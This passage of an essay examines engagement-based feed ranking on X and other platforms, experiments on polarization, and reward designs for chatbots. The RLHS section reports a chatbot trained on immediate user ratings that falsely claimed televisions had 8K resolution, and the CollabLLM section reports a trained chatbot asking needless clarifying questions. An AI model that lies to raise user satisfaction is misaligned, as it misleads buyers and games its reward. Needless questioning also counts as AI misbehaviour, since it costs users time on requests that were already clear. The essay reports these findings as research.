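In the Twitter weights that CSMaP publicised in 2023, one reply was worth 54 likes, but the weights soon changed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter kept the weights separate from its code because it adjusted them often. The updated list in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives 0.5 points for a like and 13.5 for a reply, making a reply worth 27 likes.

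In August 2026, X released its current ranking weights and much more of its code, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today reports that a reply is worth about 5 points under those weights, as much as ten likes. Copying a post's link, which suggests that someone wants to share it elsewhere, is worth about 20 points.

The table shows the two invented posts' scores under each set of weights, counting a like as 1 and ignoring everything except likes and replies. As before, the sober post about job offers has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, and the quarrelsome one has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply.

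| Weights | Likes per reply | Sober post | Quarrelsome post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, first 2023 list | 54 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Facebook, 2018, if every reply is a substantial comment | 30 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Twitter, updated 2023 list | 27 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| X, August 2026 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| X, August 2026, if a friend wrote the post | 150 | 0.25 | 1.52 |

The last row reflects a change that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, described in a post that month. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him as saying that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts that attract attention by making people angry). X knew that angry replies were bringing people more ragebait, so in July it multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends. Bier said that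 ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.

If the multiplier applies to the five-point weight, a friend's sober post now outranks a stranger's quarrel, with a score of 0.25 against 0.12. A quarrel that a friend starts outranks both. X has reduced people's exposure to angry strangers, but it still rewards argument.

Bier gave no data on the size of the fall. But the statement is unusually direct evidence about the cause, because Bier ran the product and conceded the critics' main point about how it used to work.

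The weights show less about what any one person sees. Narayanan points out that a post with twice the score does not reach twice as many people, and that the outcome depends on trained models that companies cannot release without exposing users' data. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In the published formula, predicted blocks, mutes and reports lower a post's score, so the posts that gain most are those expected to provoke many replies but few of these reactions.

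### What ranking puts in front of people

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the ten tweets the ranking would have shown them first and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order.

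The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. The largest difference was in anger, with ranked political tweets expressing 0.75 standard deviations more. If you drew one political tweet from each feed, the ranked one would be angrier about 70% of the time. After reading the ranked tweets, participants reported feeling slightly worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08.

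Only Twitter's ranked feed could include tweets from people the user didn't follow, so the order of posts doesn't explain the whole difference between it and the chronological feed. The comparison is still the right one for a user deciding which feed to open, but it can't show how much of the hostility came from favouring replies and how much from adding strangers' tweets.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, from the same winter, found that a tweet's extra exposure depended more on its rates of likes and replies than on those of retweets and quotes. This fits the published formula for replies but fits less well for likes, which had the smallest weight of the three common actions. Because a popular tweet can attract both likes and replies, it is hard to tell from an audit which prediction raised its exposure.

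A later experiment avoided some of this uncertainty because the researchers wrote the ranking themselves. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week study led by William Brady on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one showed them chronologically, and one reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific posters.

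*Detox for Social Media*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, describes an analysis of roughly 20 million posts. It reports that ranking posts by engagement rather than by time increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the 2024 American election and by nearly 80% after it. The ranking method was the same both times, so the effect presumably doubled within a few weeks because users were writing and rewarding different posts. The other two feeds in the study showed people less of this material, and people still had a good experience with them overall.

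### Whether feelings and opinions follow

Seeing angrier posts does not necessarily make people angrier. The largest test of this took place around the 2020 American election, when Meta let outside academics alter the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Guess and colleagues (*Science*, 2023) showed a random group posts in chronological order for three months. Their samples contained about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

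People whose feeds were in chronological order spent much less time on both platforms. They saw less uncivil language on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Neither their dislike of the other party nor their positions on political issues changed detectably. Other experiments in the same project, which removed reshared posts, demoted like-minded sources or removed political adverts, also found no effect on polarization.

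Researchers later found ways to change feeds without a platform's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the researchers' software moved those posts up or down in people's feeds. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party and people who saw more felt colder, in each case by about two points on a 100-point scale.

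A third group of researchers, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), studied opinions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned X users to the ranked feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 Americans took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and moved towards conservative positions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. The researchers found no change after either switch in which party people identified with or how they felt about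 the two parties.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), by Stray, Baker and colleagues, reports the longest test. The researchers held a competition for better ways to rank posts, then used a browser extension to test three of the winning designs and two of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months from September 2024 and included 9,386 people. Two designs moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth showed politicians and groups defying stereotypes, and the fifth added stories from 95 credible news sources.

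Taken together, the five designs reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with about two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarization, but that rise has been slow, so the change is small. Participants felt warmer towards their opponents and cooler towards their own side. They did not become better informed about the news, even when the extension added news to their feeds, and their support for political violence did not change.

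The result is barely significant by the usual statistical threshold, and it was one of ten outcomes the team had registered in advance. It is more credible because all five designs moved polarization in the same direction, and because the effect is close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found with a different method.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Period | Result |
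|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed replaced by time order | Three months, 2020 election | Less use; no detectable change in polarization |
| Milli and colleagues | None; participants judged tweets from both feeds | February 2023 | Ranked political tweets angrier; slightly worse feelings after each tweet |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed switched on or off | Seven weeks, 2023 | Opinions moved when switched on; feelings towards parties did not |
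| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved up or down | Ten days, 2024 campaign | About two points in feelings towards opponents |
| Stray and colleagues | Five designs that favoured constructive or informative posts | Six months, 2024 election and after | 1.5 points in the gap between parties |

The Meta experiments and the one by Piccardi and colleagues tested different changes to the feed. Ordering posts by time removes the preference for engaging posts, but it also changes almost everything else in the feed. If less incivility made people on Facebook a little warmer and more politics made them a little colder, the two effects could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed the prominence of hostile posts and left the rest of the feed largely alone. Their result shows that hostile posts affect feelings, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking as a whole does.

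Turning a ranked feed off also doesn't necessarily undo the effects of turning it on. In the X experiment, the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* gives this as the reason turning the ranking off did so little. Nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had used a ranked feed for years, and the researchers could only take it away. Removing it could produce a null result because the ranking had no effect, or because it had an early effect that lasted.

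Some effects are also too small for most experiments to detect. By the standard formula, a simple comparison needs about 21,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues needed fewer people because they measured how each person's answers changed over time. The Meta studies rule out a large effect from showing posts in chronological order for three months, but they could easily have missed one this small.

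The 2020 election also complicates the comparison. Facebook had emergency measures against misinformation in place around the vote, so the ranked feed may have been less inflammatory than usual. People were also hearing about politics from other sources, which may have hidden some of the feed's effect. Yet Piccardi and colleagues found their effect during a campaign, so an election does not by itself make a feed's effect undetectable.

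The ten-day experiment produced a slightly larger shift than the six-month one, though the first measured only feelings towards opponents and the second measured the gap between parties. If exposure to hostile posts added a little more dislike each week, the longer experiment should have found a much larger shift. Feelings probably adjust to a new feed fairly quickly and then stop changing. The longer experiment also changed only what people saw on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

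Milli and colleagues asked about feelings immediately after each tweet, when a reaction is easiest to detect. But a tweet can annoy someone without changing her view of her opponents later that day. The evidence is therefore strongest for effects on what users see, moderate for short-lived feelings and weak for lasting dislike. One good experiment found that opinions shifted towards one side's positions rather than towards endless dispute.

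### Whether people want the fight

All of this might just show that people enjoy conflict. If so, a ranking that predicts replies only gives users what they already want, and a feed without arguments would bore them. Research on YouTube supports some caution about blaming the ranking. Critics long suspected that its recommendations led ordinary viewers to extremist channels, but as Milli and colleagues recount, later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites.

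There is also good evidence that hostile posts attract activity. Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others, which found that toxic content causes people to engage more. That leaves open whether people who engage with a post want more like it.

Milli and colleagues asked participants how much they wanted to see the tweets they were shown. Across all topics, participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones, by 0.18. A ranking that simply reflected people's wishes should not do worse on politics, where it changed the feed most, than showing the newest tweets.

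The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So people do want some hostility, as long as it is aimed at the other side. A feed that gave them exactly what they asked for might contain fewer arguments and more agreement about how bad the opponents are, which could make a dispute look settled when it isn't.

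Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, separated likes from replies. They collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and compared the values expressed in the posts, such as tolerance or dominance, with the values those users said they held. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to match their values, while the posts that X's ranking promoted tended to clash with them.

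The clash came mainly from replies. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with and replied to things they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet they seemed to affect the ranking more than the rest did. This effect was stronger among Democrats, perhaps because they replied more to posts they disliked or because X had more conservative posts for them to dislike.

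The study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the mismatch, but together with the published weights and Bier's account, it is fairly strong evidence that they did. The updated 2023 list weights a reply as much as 27 likes. At that weight, the 6.8 replies in every hundred interactions would count as much as 184 likes, while the other 93 interactions would count as only 93 even if all of them were likes. X may have used different weights by late 2024. When the woman replies to a stranger that only a fool would ignore a repayment clause, she is in effect requesting more posts by strangers like him.

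What people say they value may not predict what they would enjoy, because they may describe a nobler feed than the one they would like to use. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults readily distinguished posts that would draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed should favour, and they may well have been right about both. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that when people set up a feed according to their own values, its order was unrelated to that of X's feed, but only longer use would show whether they would stay with it.

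Behaviour is harder to dismiss. Under the designs that Stray and colleagues tested, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more (about 19 seconds) on X. These changes are tiny and cover only desktop use, and time spent is no better than replies at establishing what people want. But if X's users had come for the arguments, a feed with more constructive posts and more news should have driven some of them away. People did report slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes.

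In 2020, Facebook cut the weight its feed ranking gave the angry emoji to zero. According to internal documents reported by the *Washington Post*, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content but were as active as before.

Ranking by engagement did increase use of these platforms. Use fell on Facebook and Instagram when posts appeared in chronological order, and it rose on X with the ranked feed. The ranking is good at finding posts that hold people's attention, many of which have nothing to do with politics. It seems to promote arguments too because replies are easy to count and platforms gave them a high weight.

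Ranking also creates some of the demand for what it shows. The ranked feed on X changed whom people followed, and the effect lasted, so a researcher who later treated their list of accounts as a record of free choice would be measuring the ranking's influence. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their comparison of ranked and time-ordered feeds. It would make the difference they found too small, because earlier recommendations would have led users to follow some of the hostile accounts in the time-ordered feed. The people on X changed only a list of accounts and some opinions, unlike the simulated users whose tastes a recommender could rewrite, but even these changes make it harder to tell whether a feed is meeting a demand or creating one.

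### How long a dispute lasts

The experiments above measured what people saw, how they felt, what they believed and how long they stayed. They do not show whether the ranking made any particular argument last longer or end in agreement less often. A feed could show people more hostile posts without prolonging their disputes. Two hundred people could argue furiously about first offers for an hour, agree that the answer depends on the contract, and never return to it, while a dozen others could have the same polite disagreement every week for a year.

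The design of those experiments makes it hard, even in principle, to measure whether ranking by engagement keeps a dispute going, because a dispute depends on everyone taking part. If researchers change the feed of one person in a 200-person dispute, the other 199 carry on as before. Stray and colleagues say their experiment cannot estimate what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for all users.

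An experiment that alters only a few readers' feeds could miss a large effect on the length of arguments. Suppose each post in a thread draws 0.9 further posts on average. A thread then averages 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 posts, counting the first. If ranking by engagement gets each post 5% more replies, a change any one reader would hardly notice, the average rises to 0.945 and the thread grows to about 18 posts. But if researchers alter the feeds of only one reader in a thousand, the average rises to at most 0.90005 and the thread stays at about 10 posts. These figures are invented, and real threads also end for reasons the calculation leaves out, such as people going to sleep.

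Published code gives some clues about the direction of the effect. Twitter's updated 2023 list gave 75 points, as much as 150 likes, to a predicted reply that the post's author would then engage with. Suppose the quarrelsome post about job offers has a 1% chance of drawing a reply from the woman, and its author answers one reply in five. The chance of an answered reply is then 0.002, which adds 0.002 × 150, or 0.30, to the post's score of 0.29, roughly doubling it. The bonus favours authors who keep exchanges going, whether they answer questions or trade insults.

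Other parts of the system work against long disputes. In its description of the code from May 2026, X (2026) lists filters that remove posts over a certain age, posts the user has already seen and extra branches of the same conversation. A post therefore cannot stay at the top of a user's feed for weeks, however many replies it attracts.

The same filters apply to good answers. A post explaining how repayment clauses work eventually becomes too old to show, so a person who joins the argument later may never see it. A new provocation can restart the dispute, but the explanation reappears only if somebody writes it again. None of the actions that X says it predicts, from likes to reports, records whether a reader learned what she wanted to know. X also scores each post independently of the other candidates, so the ranking has no way to ensure that a correction appears after the claim it corrects.

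Ranking may also influence people's willingness to write new provocations. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated social network. Engagement ranking filled their feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured their own side. Participants overestimated how normal such posts were, which partly explained why they intended to write more of them. In the Bluesky study, people with the engagement feed also overestimated how much partisans disliked each other, according to MediaCat's *Study*. Intentions on a simulated network are weak evidence about what people post on a real one, but they are consistent with the complaints of the European parties in 2018.

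A proper test would assign rankings to whole communities rather than to individuals. Reddit would suit it well because each forum has its own members and threads. The company could take a few thousand forums and rank comments by predicted replies in half of them and by time in the other half. Researchers would then record how many days each dispute lasted, how often the same claim came back within a month, and whether the participants' later posts agreed more than their earlier ones. They would need all three measures because people in a long thread may be slowly working out the answer, and a short thread may have ended only because the person who was right gave up.

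## Objectives that reward a settled question

People stop searching when they have found an answer and also when they have given up, and search engines faced this problem long before chatbots did. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes an experiment on Bing in which a fault gave some users very poor results. Those users each made over 10% more distinct queries, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. They had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts were now more relevant compared with the poor results.

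Two of Bing's main goals were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so on paper the fault looked like a success. As Kohavi and colleagues point out, a company that trusted those figures would make its results worse on purpose. To find a better measure, they split the month's queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenters set the number of users in each group, so a change to the product can affect total queries only through sessions per user and queries per session. Suppose 1,000 users have ten sessions each and make two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If worse results raise queries per session to 2.3 and cut sessions per user to 9.6, the total rises to 22,080. In this invented example, total queries grow by about 10% even though people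 come back less often.

The team therefore recommended increasing sessions per user, on the assumption that satisfied users return, and reducing queries per task. The second goal applied only if users completed the task, because people who abandon a search also stop entering queries. Bing had no good way to identify tasks, so it used sessions instead. This measure can still reward failure, because someone who finds nothing before dinner and tries again afterwards is counted as having two sessions.

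### A charge for every question

Developers can build a similar trade-off into a chatbot's training. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, trained a chatbot to ask questions when a request leaves out something it needs. The basic reward for a whole conversation is

R = F₁ − λL

where L is the number of turns the chatbot spends asking and λ is the charge for each one. F₁ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the final answer covers the user's requirements. It falls if the answer misses a requirement or assumes one that the user never had.

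Suppose the woman with the job offer types only "job offer advice". The table uses invented coverage scores to show how the charge affects the best number of questions.

| Questions asked | Coverage | Reward if λ = 0.02 | Reward if λ = 0.1 | Reward if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

The chatbot does best by asking two questions under the smallest penalty, one under the middle penalty, and none under the largest, where it should answer immediately and guess any missing information. Critics of length penalties worry about this last case, and only a sensible choice of λ prevents it here.

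The team started with real requests to a commercial assistant, kept the 4,930 that were complete, and removed details from them. A request for a Japanese restaurant in Palo Alto, suitable for a business dinner at about $120 a head, became "Palo Alto Japanese food". A language model then played the user and revealed a missing detail only when the chatbot asked about it. The reward for each question combined credit for the details it uncovered, up to a cap, with the average reward of the conversations that could follow.

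Before this training, seven models asked a question in response to at most 11% of the vague requests. Training raised that rate for one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, from about 2% to between 88% and 91%, and the model still asked questions in response to only 5.2% of the complete requests. When the researchers prompted the same model to ask questions instead of training it, it did so for 42.8% of the complete requests. So training can teach a chatbot to ask questions without giving it the habit of asking needless ones, which Beam's developers had to remove. A teaser would also gain nothing under this reward, because the simulated conversation ends as soon as the chatbot answers.

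However, the reward does little to prevent false resolution, because it measures whether an answer addresses what the user wanted, not whether it is true. A chatbot could recommend a restaurant that has closed and still receive the full reward. Leaving out the repayment clause might not lower its reward either, because the clause is a fact in the woman's letter, not one of her requirements.

The method also assumes that users already know what they want. Zhang and colleagues concede that preferences can emerge or change during a conversation, and someone still working out what she wants from a job has no fixed preferences for the chatbot to discover. The researchers also expect smaller gains with real people, because their simulated users always cooperated. Two human judges agreed that nearly all the vague requests called for a clarifying question, but they had seen the complete versions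 of those requests. Many people who type "Palo Alto Japanese food" would be happy with a short list of restaurants at different prices, much like OpenAI's preferred answer about colleges in Rochester.

### Rewards for the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, judge each response by what happens after it. For every candidate response, they simulate the next few turns several times and average the scores of the resulting conversations:

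score = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Tokens are the word fragments the user has to read and write. A second language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Task success is measured against a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem or a set of tests for a computer program, so the chatbot loses points if it confidently ends on a wrong answer. This protects against false resolution better than a coverage score does, but only when a reference exists, and there is none for a question such as whether to take a particular job.

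The researchers tested the trained chatbot with 201 people who were writing blog posts, stories or personal statements. Those who used it were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. The task required at least eight turns, so the experiment can't show whether people would have stopped sooner if allowed.

Two parts of the formula weaken the length penalty. The penalty can't exceed 1, so if λ were 0.0005, it would stop growing once a conversation reached 2,000 tokens. A lively conversation can also score up to 1 for interactivity, which would cancel the penalty completely. Wu and colleagues include engagement among the qualities the interactivity term is meant to capture, so their objective partly rewards what a length penalty is supposed to restrain.

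In one of their own tests, which mixed ambiguous and clear questions, training raised the share of ambiguous questions that the chatbot asked about from 16% to 53%. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%, so it asked for needless clarification nearly three times as often. Some people in the writing study also complained that it asked for information they had already given. How often it asks seems to depend on the subject, because when Zhang and colleagues tried the same chatbot on their vague everyday requests, it asked about only 3% to 4% of them.

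### Ratings after the consequences

Users give most ratings before they know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when they give them afterwards. The main experiment used a shopping chatbot that could see every product's features, while the user had to ask about them. A user might need a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the user, and buying a product without the required feature was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 was worth 0.8.

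Language models played the users and gave the ratings. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the users' decisions fell below zero. In one example, it falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. Another version was trained on ratings given after a language model had simulated the outcome of the purchase. That chatbot truthfully said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

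An immediate rating depends on how the user expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by lying. The simulated outcome comes from a model that is not given the conversation, so a lie cannot improve the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot still cannot influence the simulation's errors.

They then tested both chatbots with 200 people.

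| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At the end of the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, although one had led many of them to buy the wrong product. This is strong evidence that a satisfied user may not have a correct answer. The test was fairly artificial, though, since people chose from a few fixed questions and the chatbots gave prewritten replies.

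In this design, ratings given in hindsight can miss some false answers. Buyers found out whether the product met their needs, but people who bought nothing got no further information. A chatbot that wrongly told someone that no product was suitable would therefore not get a bad rating, even though the user had stopped looking because of false information.

Ratings of outcomes can also reward luck. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman to accept and doesn't mention the repayment clause. She rates this advice 5 if she stays in the job for a year, and 1 if she leaves early and has to repay the bonus. She would rate an honest warning 4 in either case. If she leaves early in 20% of the simulated futures, the bad advice averages 4.2, which is higher than the warning's score. The warning scores higher only if she leaves early in more than 25% of them. A developer could reduce this problem by also telling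 the rater what the chatbot knew and left out.

Hindsight should help with questions that ought to stay open. A chatbot that admits it can't know whether an employer will survive the year may disappoint the user at first, but the admission will still look sensible a year later. Liang and colleagues have not tested such cases, and they say decisions with long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

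### Payment for each resolved case

Some sellers of customer-service chatbots charge for each case the chatbot settles, which gives them a financial reason to end conversations. In 2023, Intercom began charging 99 cents per resolution for its chatbot, Fin. Under its published rule, a case counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left after the last answer without asking for more help.

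Under the second condition, a customer who gives up can count as a resolution. Suppose 100 people ask a shop's chatbot about missing refunds. It solves the problem for 50, 20 ask for a human, and 30 leave in frustration. The chatbot's seller could bill for 80 resolutions, or $79.20, but only $49.50 of that would be for solved problems. If the seller then made the route to a human harder to find, and ten of the 20 gave up as well, the bill would rise by $9.90 even though the chatbot had solved no more problems.

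This is the reverse of the incentive that worries critics of engagement. A chatbot supplier that is paid when customers stop replying gains from curt answers and from customers who lose patience. The shop has some protection because it can see repeat contacts and complaints, and it can switch suppliers. Its customers have less protection, especially if the shop also wants to hear from them less often.

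Zendesk, a competitor, uses a language model to review a conversation after the customer has gone quiet and judge whether the chatbot resolved the problem. This should catch cases where the chatbot plainly missed the point, but a transcript can't show whether a promised refund arrived. A better contract would delay payment for a week or two, cancel it if the customer came back with the same problem, and have someone independent call a random sample of customers who went silent. Those calls matter most because customers who have given up don't make contact again.

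### Asking users what was worth their time

A feed doesn't produce a final answer that can be checked, so platforms have tried asking people about what they saw. YouTube surveys some viewers, asking them to rate videos they have watched from one to five stars. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, said in 2021 that the company counts watch time as valued only for videos that get four or five stars. Few people answer the surveys, so YouTube trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer.

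A platform can add that prediction to the ranking formula:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + wₛ × P(would call it worth the time)

Suppose 60% of readers would say the sober post about job offers was worth their time, and 30% would say the same about the quarrelsome one. Under X's weights from August 2026, the quarrelsome post leads by only 0.12 to 0.11, so the sober one moves ahead once the survey answer is worth more than about 0.03 likes. Under Twitter's first list from 2023, the lead is 0.56 to 0.15, and the survey answer would have to be worth about 1.4 likes for the sober post to catch up. A company can therefore run and publicise surveys but give the answers too little weight to change what people see.

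Survey answers also share some weaknesses with a thumbs-up. People answer soon after seeing a post, when they may not know whether it was right. In the experiment by Milli and colleagues, a feed built from people's stated wishes still contained many attacks on their political opponents. Platforms could apply the idea behind hindsight ratings to surveys by asking people a week later whether a post had helped them, though even fewer people would probably remember the post.

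### Notes that both sides find helpful

A dispute between two groups needs a different test, because each may think its side has already settled the matter. The paper *Community Notes* (2025) describes bridging algorithms, which reward content that appeals to people with different political views. X uses one to decide which corrections to show. Volunteers write a short note under a misleading post, other volunteers rate it, and the public sees the note only if the algorithm classifies it as helpful. Meta modelled its programme on X's.

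The algorithm tries to explain each rating with a simple formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average of all ratings and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ, so their product is high when a note suits the rater's side. The remaining approval is attributed to iₙ, the note's own helpfulness. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from past ratings, without any labels for who is on which side. It then shows notes whose iₙ passes a threshold, usually given as 0.40 in X's documentation.

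Suppose 100 people rate two notes under the post that says only fools take a first offer. Eighty share one viewpoint (fᵤ = 1) and twenty the opposite one (fᵤ = −1). One note mocks people who negotiate. The other says that some contracts require employees to repay a signing bonus and links to an example.

| Note | Larger group rating it helpful | Smaller group rating it helpful | All raters | Slant, fₙ | Helpfulness, iₙ |
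|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneers at negotiators | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Explains repayment clauses | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 | 0.45 |

The sneer would win a majority vote. The algorithm instead uses the midpoint between the two groups, which is 0.50 for the sneer and 0.65 for the explanation. With μ at 0.20 and equally generous raters, the sneer scores 0.30 and stays hidden, while the explanation scores 0.45 and appears. The real calculation also pulls all the estimates towards zero, so a note cannot pass on just a few ratings. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) explains that many positive ratings are not enough if the raters' politics predict them. Researchers also use this score, iₙ, to measure quality, as in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

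Twitter replaced majority rule with this method in March 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) studies how contributors rated notes before and after the change and concludes that it reduced polarization. But Twitter announced the new rule to contributors inside the rating page and expanded the programme at the same time. Raters may have responded to being told that agreement across viewpoints now mattered, as well as to the algorithm.

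### Slow notes and missing notes

The main weakness of bridging is that agreement takes time. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while a post typically collects half its reposts in 6.25 hours. If the repost rate decays exponentially, about 87% of reposts have happened by the time the note appears. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found similar delays for health claims, where the first note took a median of 10.4 hours and the verdict on it another 7.2.

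Most notes never appear. In the health study, 87.9% never collected enough ratings for a verdict. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* reports that the share of notes X classed as helpful has broadly fallen since May 2024, and warns that volunteers may stop writing if nobody sees their work. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that X's notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false election claims it checked. Only 13 of the false posts had received a correction, according to the Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

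Bridging deals with false resolution by hiding a note until people who usually disagree find it helpful, but those people can agree on something false. Some evidence suggests that notes classed as helpful also tend to be accurate, at least on certain subjects, so false notes may be less of a problem than true ones that never appear. If one side rejects a fact, the algorithm treats the matter as unsettled and the note stays hidden. *Community Notes* cites a 2024 report from the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation failed to win enough agreement.

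For disagreements about values, that silence is probably right. But volunteers don't always keep to facts. Arora and colleagues dropped 11 claims from their data because the note writers argued with a post instead of correcting it. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found a similar problem on Meta's platforms during the first nationwide US election since the company replaced professional fact-checkers in the country.

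Language models can now write notes for X, and a field test found that raters preferred them to human notes on the same posts. This does little to shorten the delay in rating, since volunteers still have to judge every note. Arora and colleagues propose reusing notes already rated helpful. Of 340 sampled claims that had received notes on X, 140 also appeared on Bluesky, in 916 matches. For 48% of those matches, the helpful note already existed when the Bluesky post appeared. For the rest, it arrived a median of about half a day later.

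Reusing old notes would help with disputes that restart whenever someone repeats the original claim, because nobody would have to rewrite the explanation. X already does this for matching images and videos. For text, Arora and colleagues built a system that narrows millions of posts down to likely matches and asks a language model whether the old note applies. It costs about $151 per million posts. In a test on new posts, 72.6% of its matches were correct, so more than a quarter of the notes would have appeared under posts they didn't fit. In one kind of error, a post complained about "that guy" without naming anyone, and the model took the name from the note. A wrongly attached note could itself cause false resolution, because it looks like something people have agreed on when nobody has judged whether it fits the new post.

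Notes appear to reduce the further spread of misleading posts. They may not shorten the arguments underneath, since a note can stop people sharing a post while those already in the thread carry on. Some researchers want to use bridging to rank the posts themselves, and one of the designs that Stray and colleagues tested did something close to this with political posts. Such a ranking would favour the explanation of repayment clauses over the insult. It would also favour posts that people on both sides enjoy but that don't settle anything, such as a photograph of a dog.

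### Company promises and legal limits

OpenAI's goals for ChatGPT, announced in August 2025, resemble those Kohavi and colleagues chose for Bing, since the company wants users to finish what they came to do and then return. The announcement also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The reminder pictured had two buttons, one to keep chatting and one to say the chat had been helpful. Neither fit a user who wanted to stop because the conversation was going nowhere, so the clicks would be a poor measure of whether users had settled their questions if OpenAI ever used them that way.

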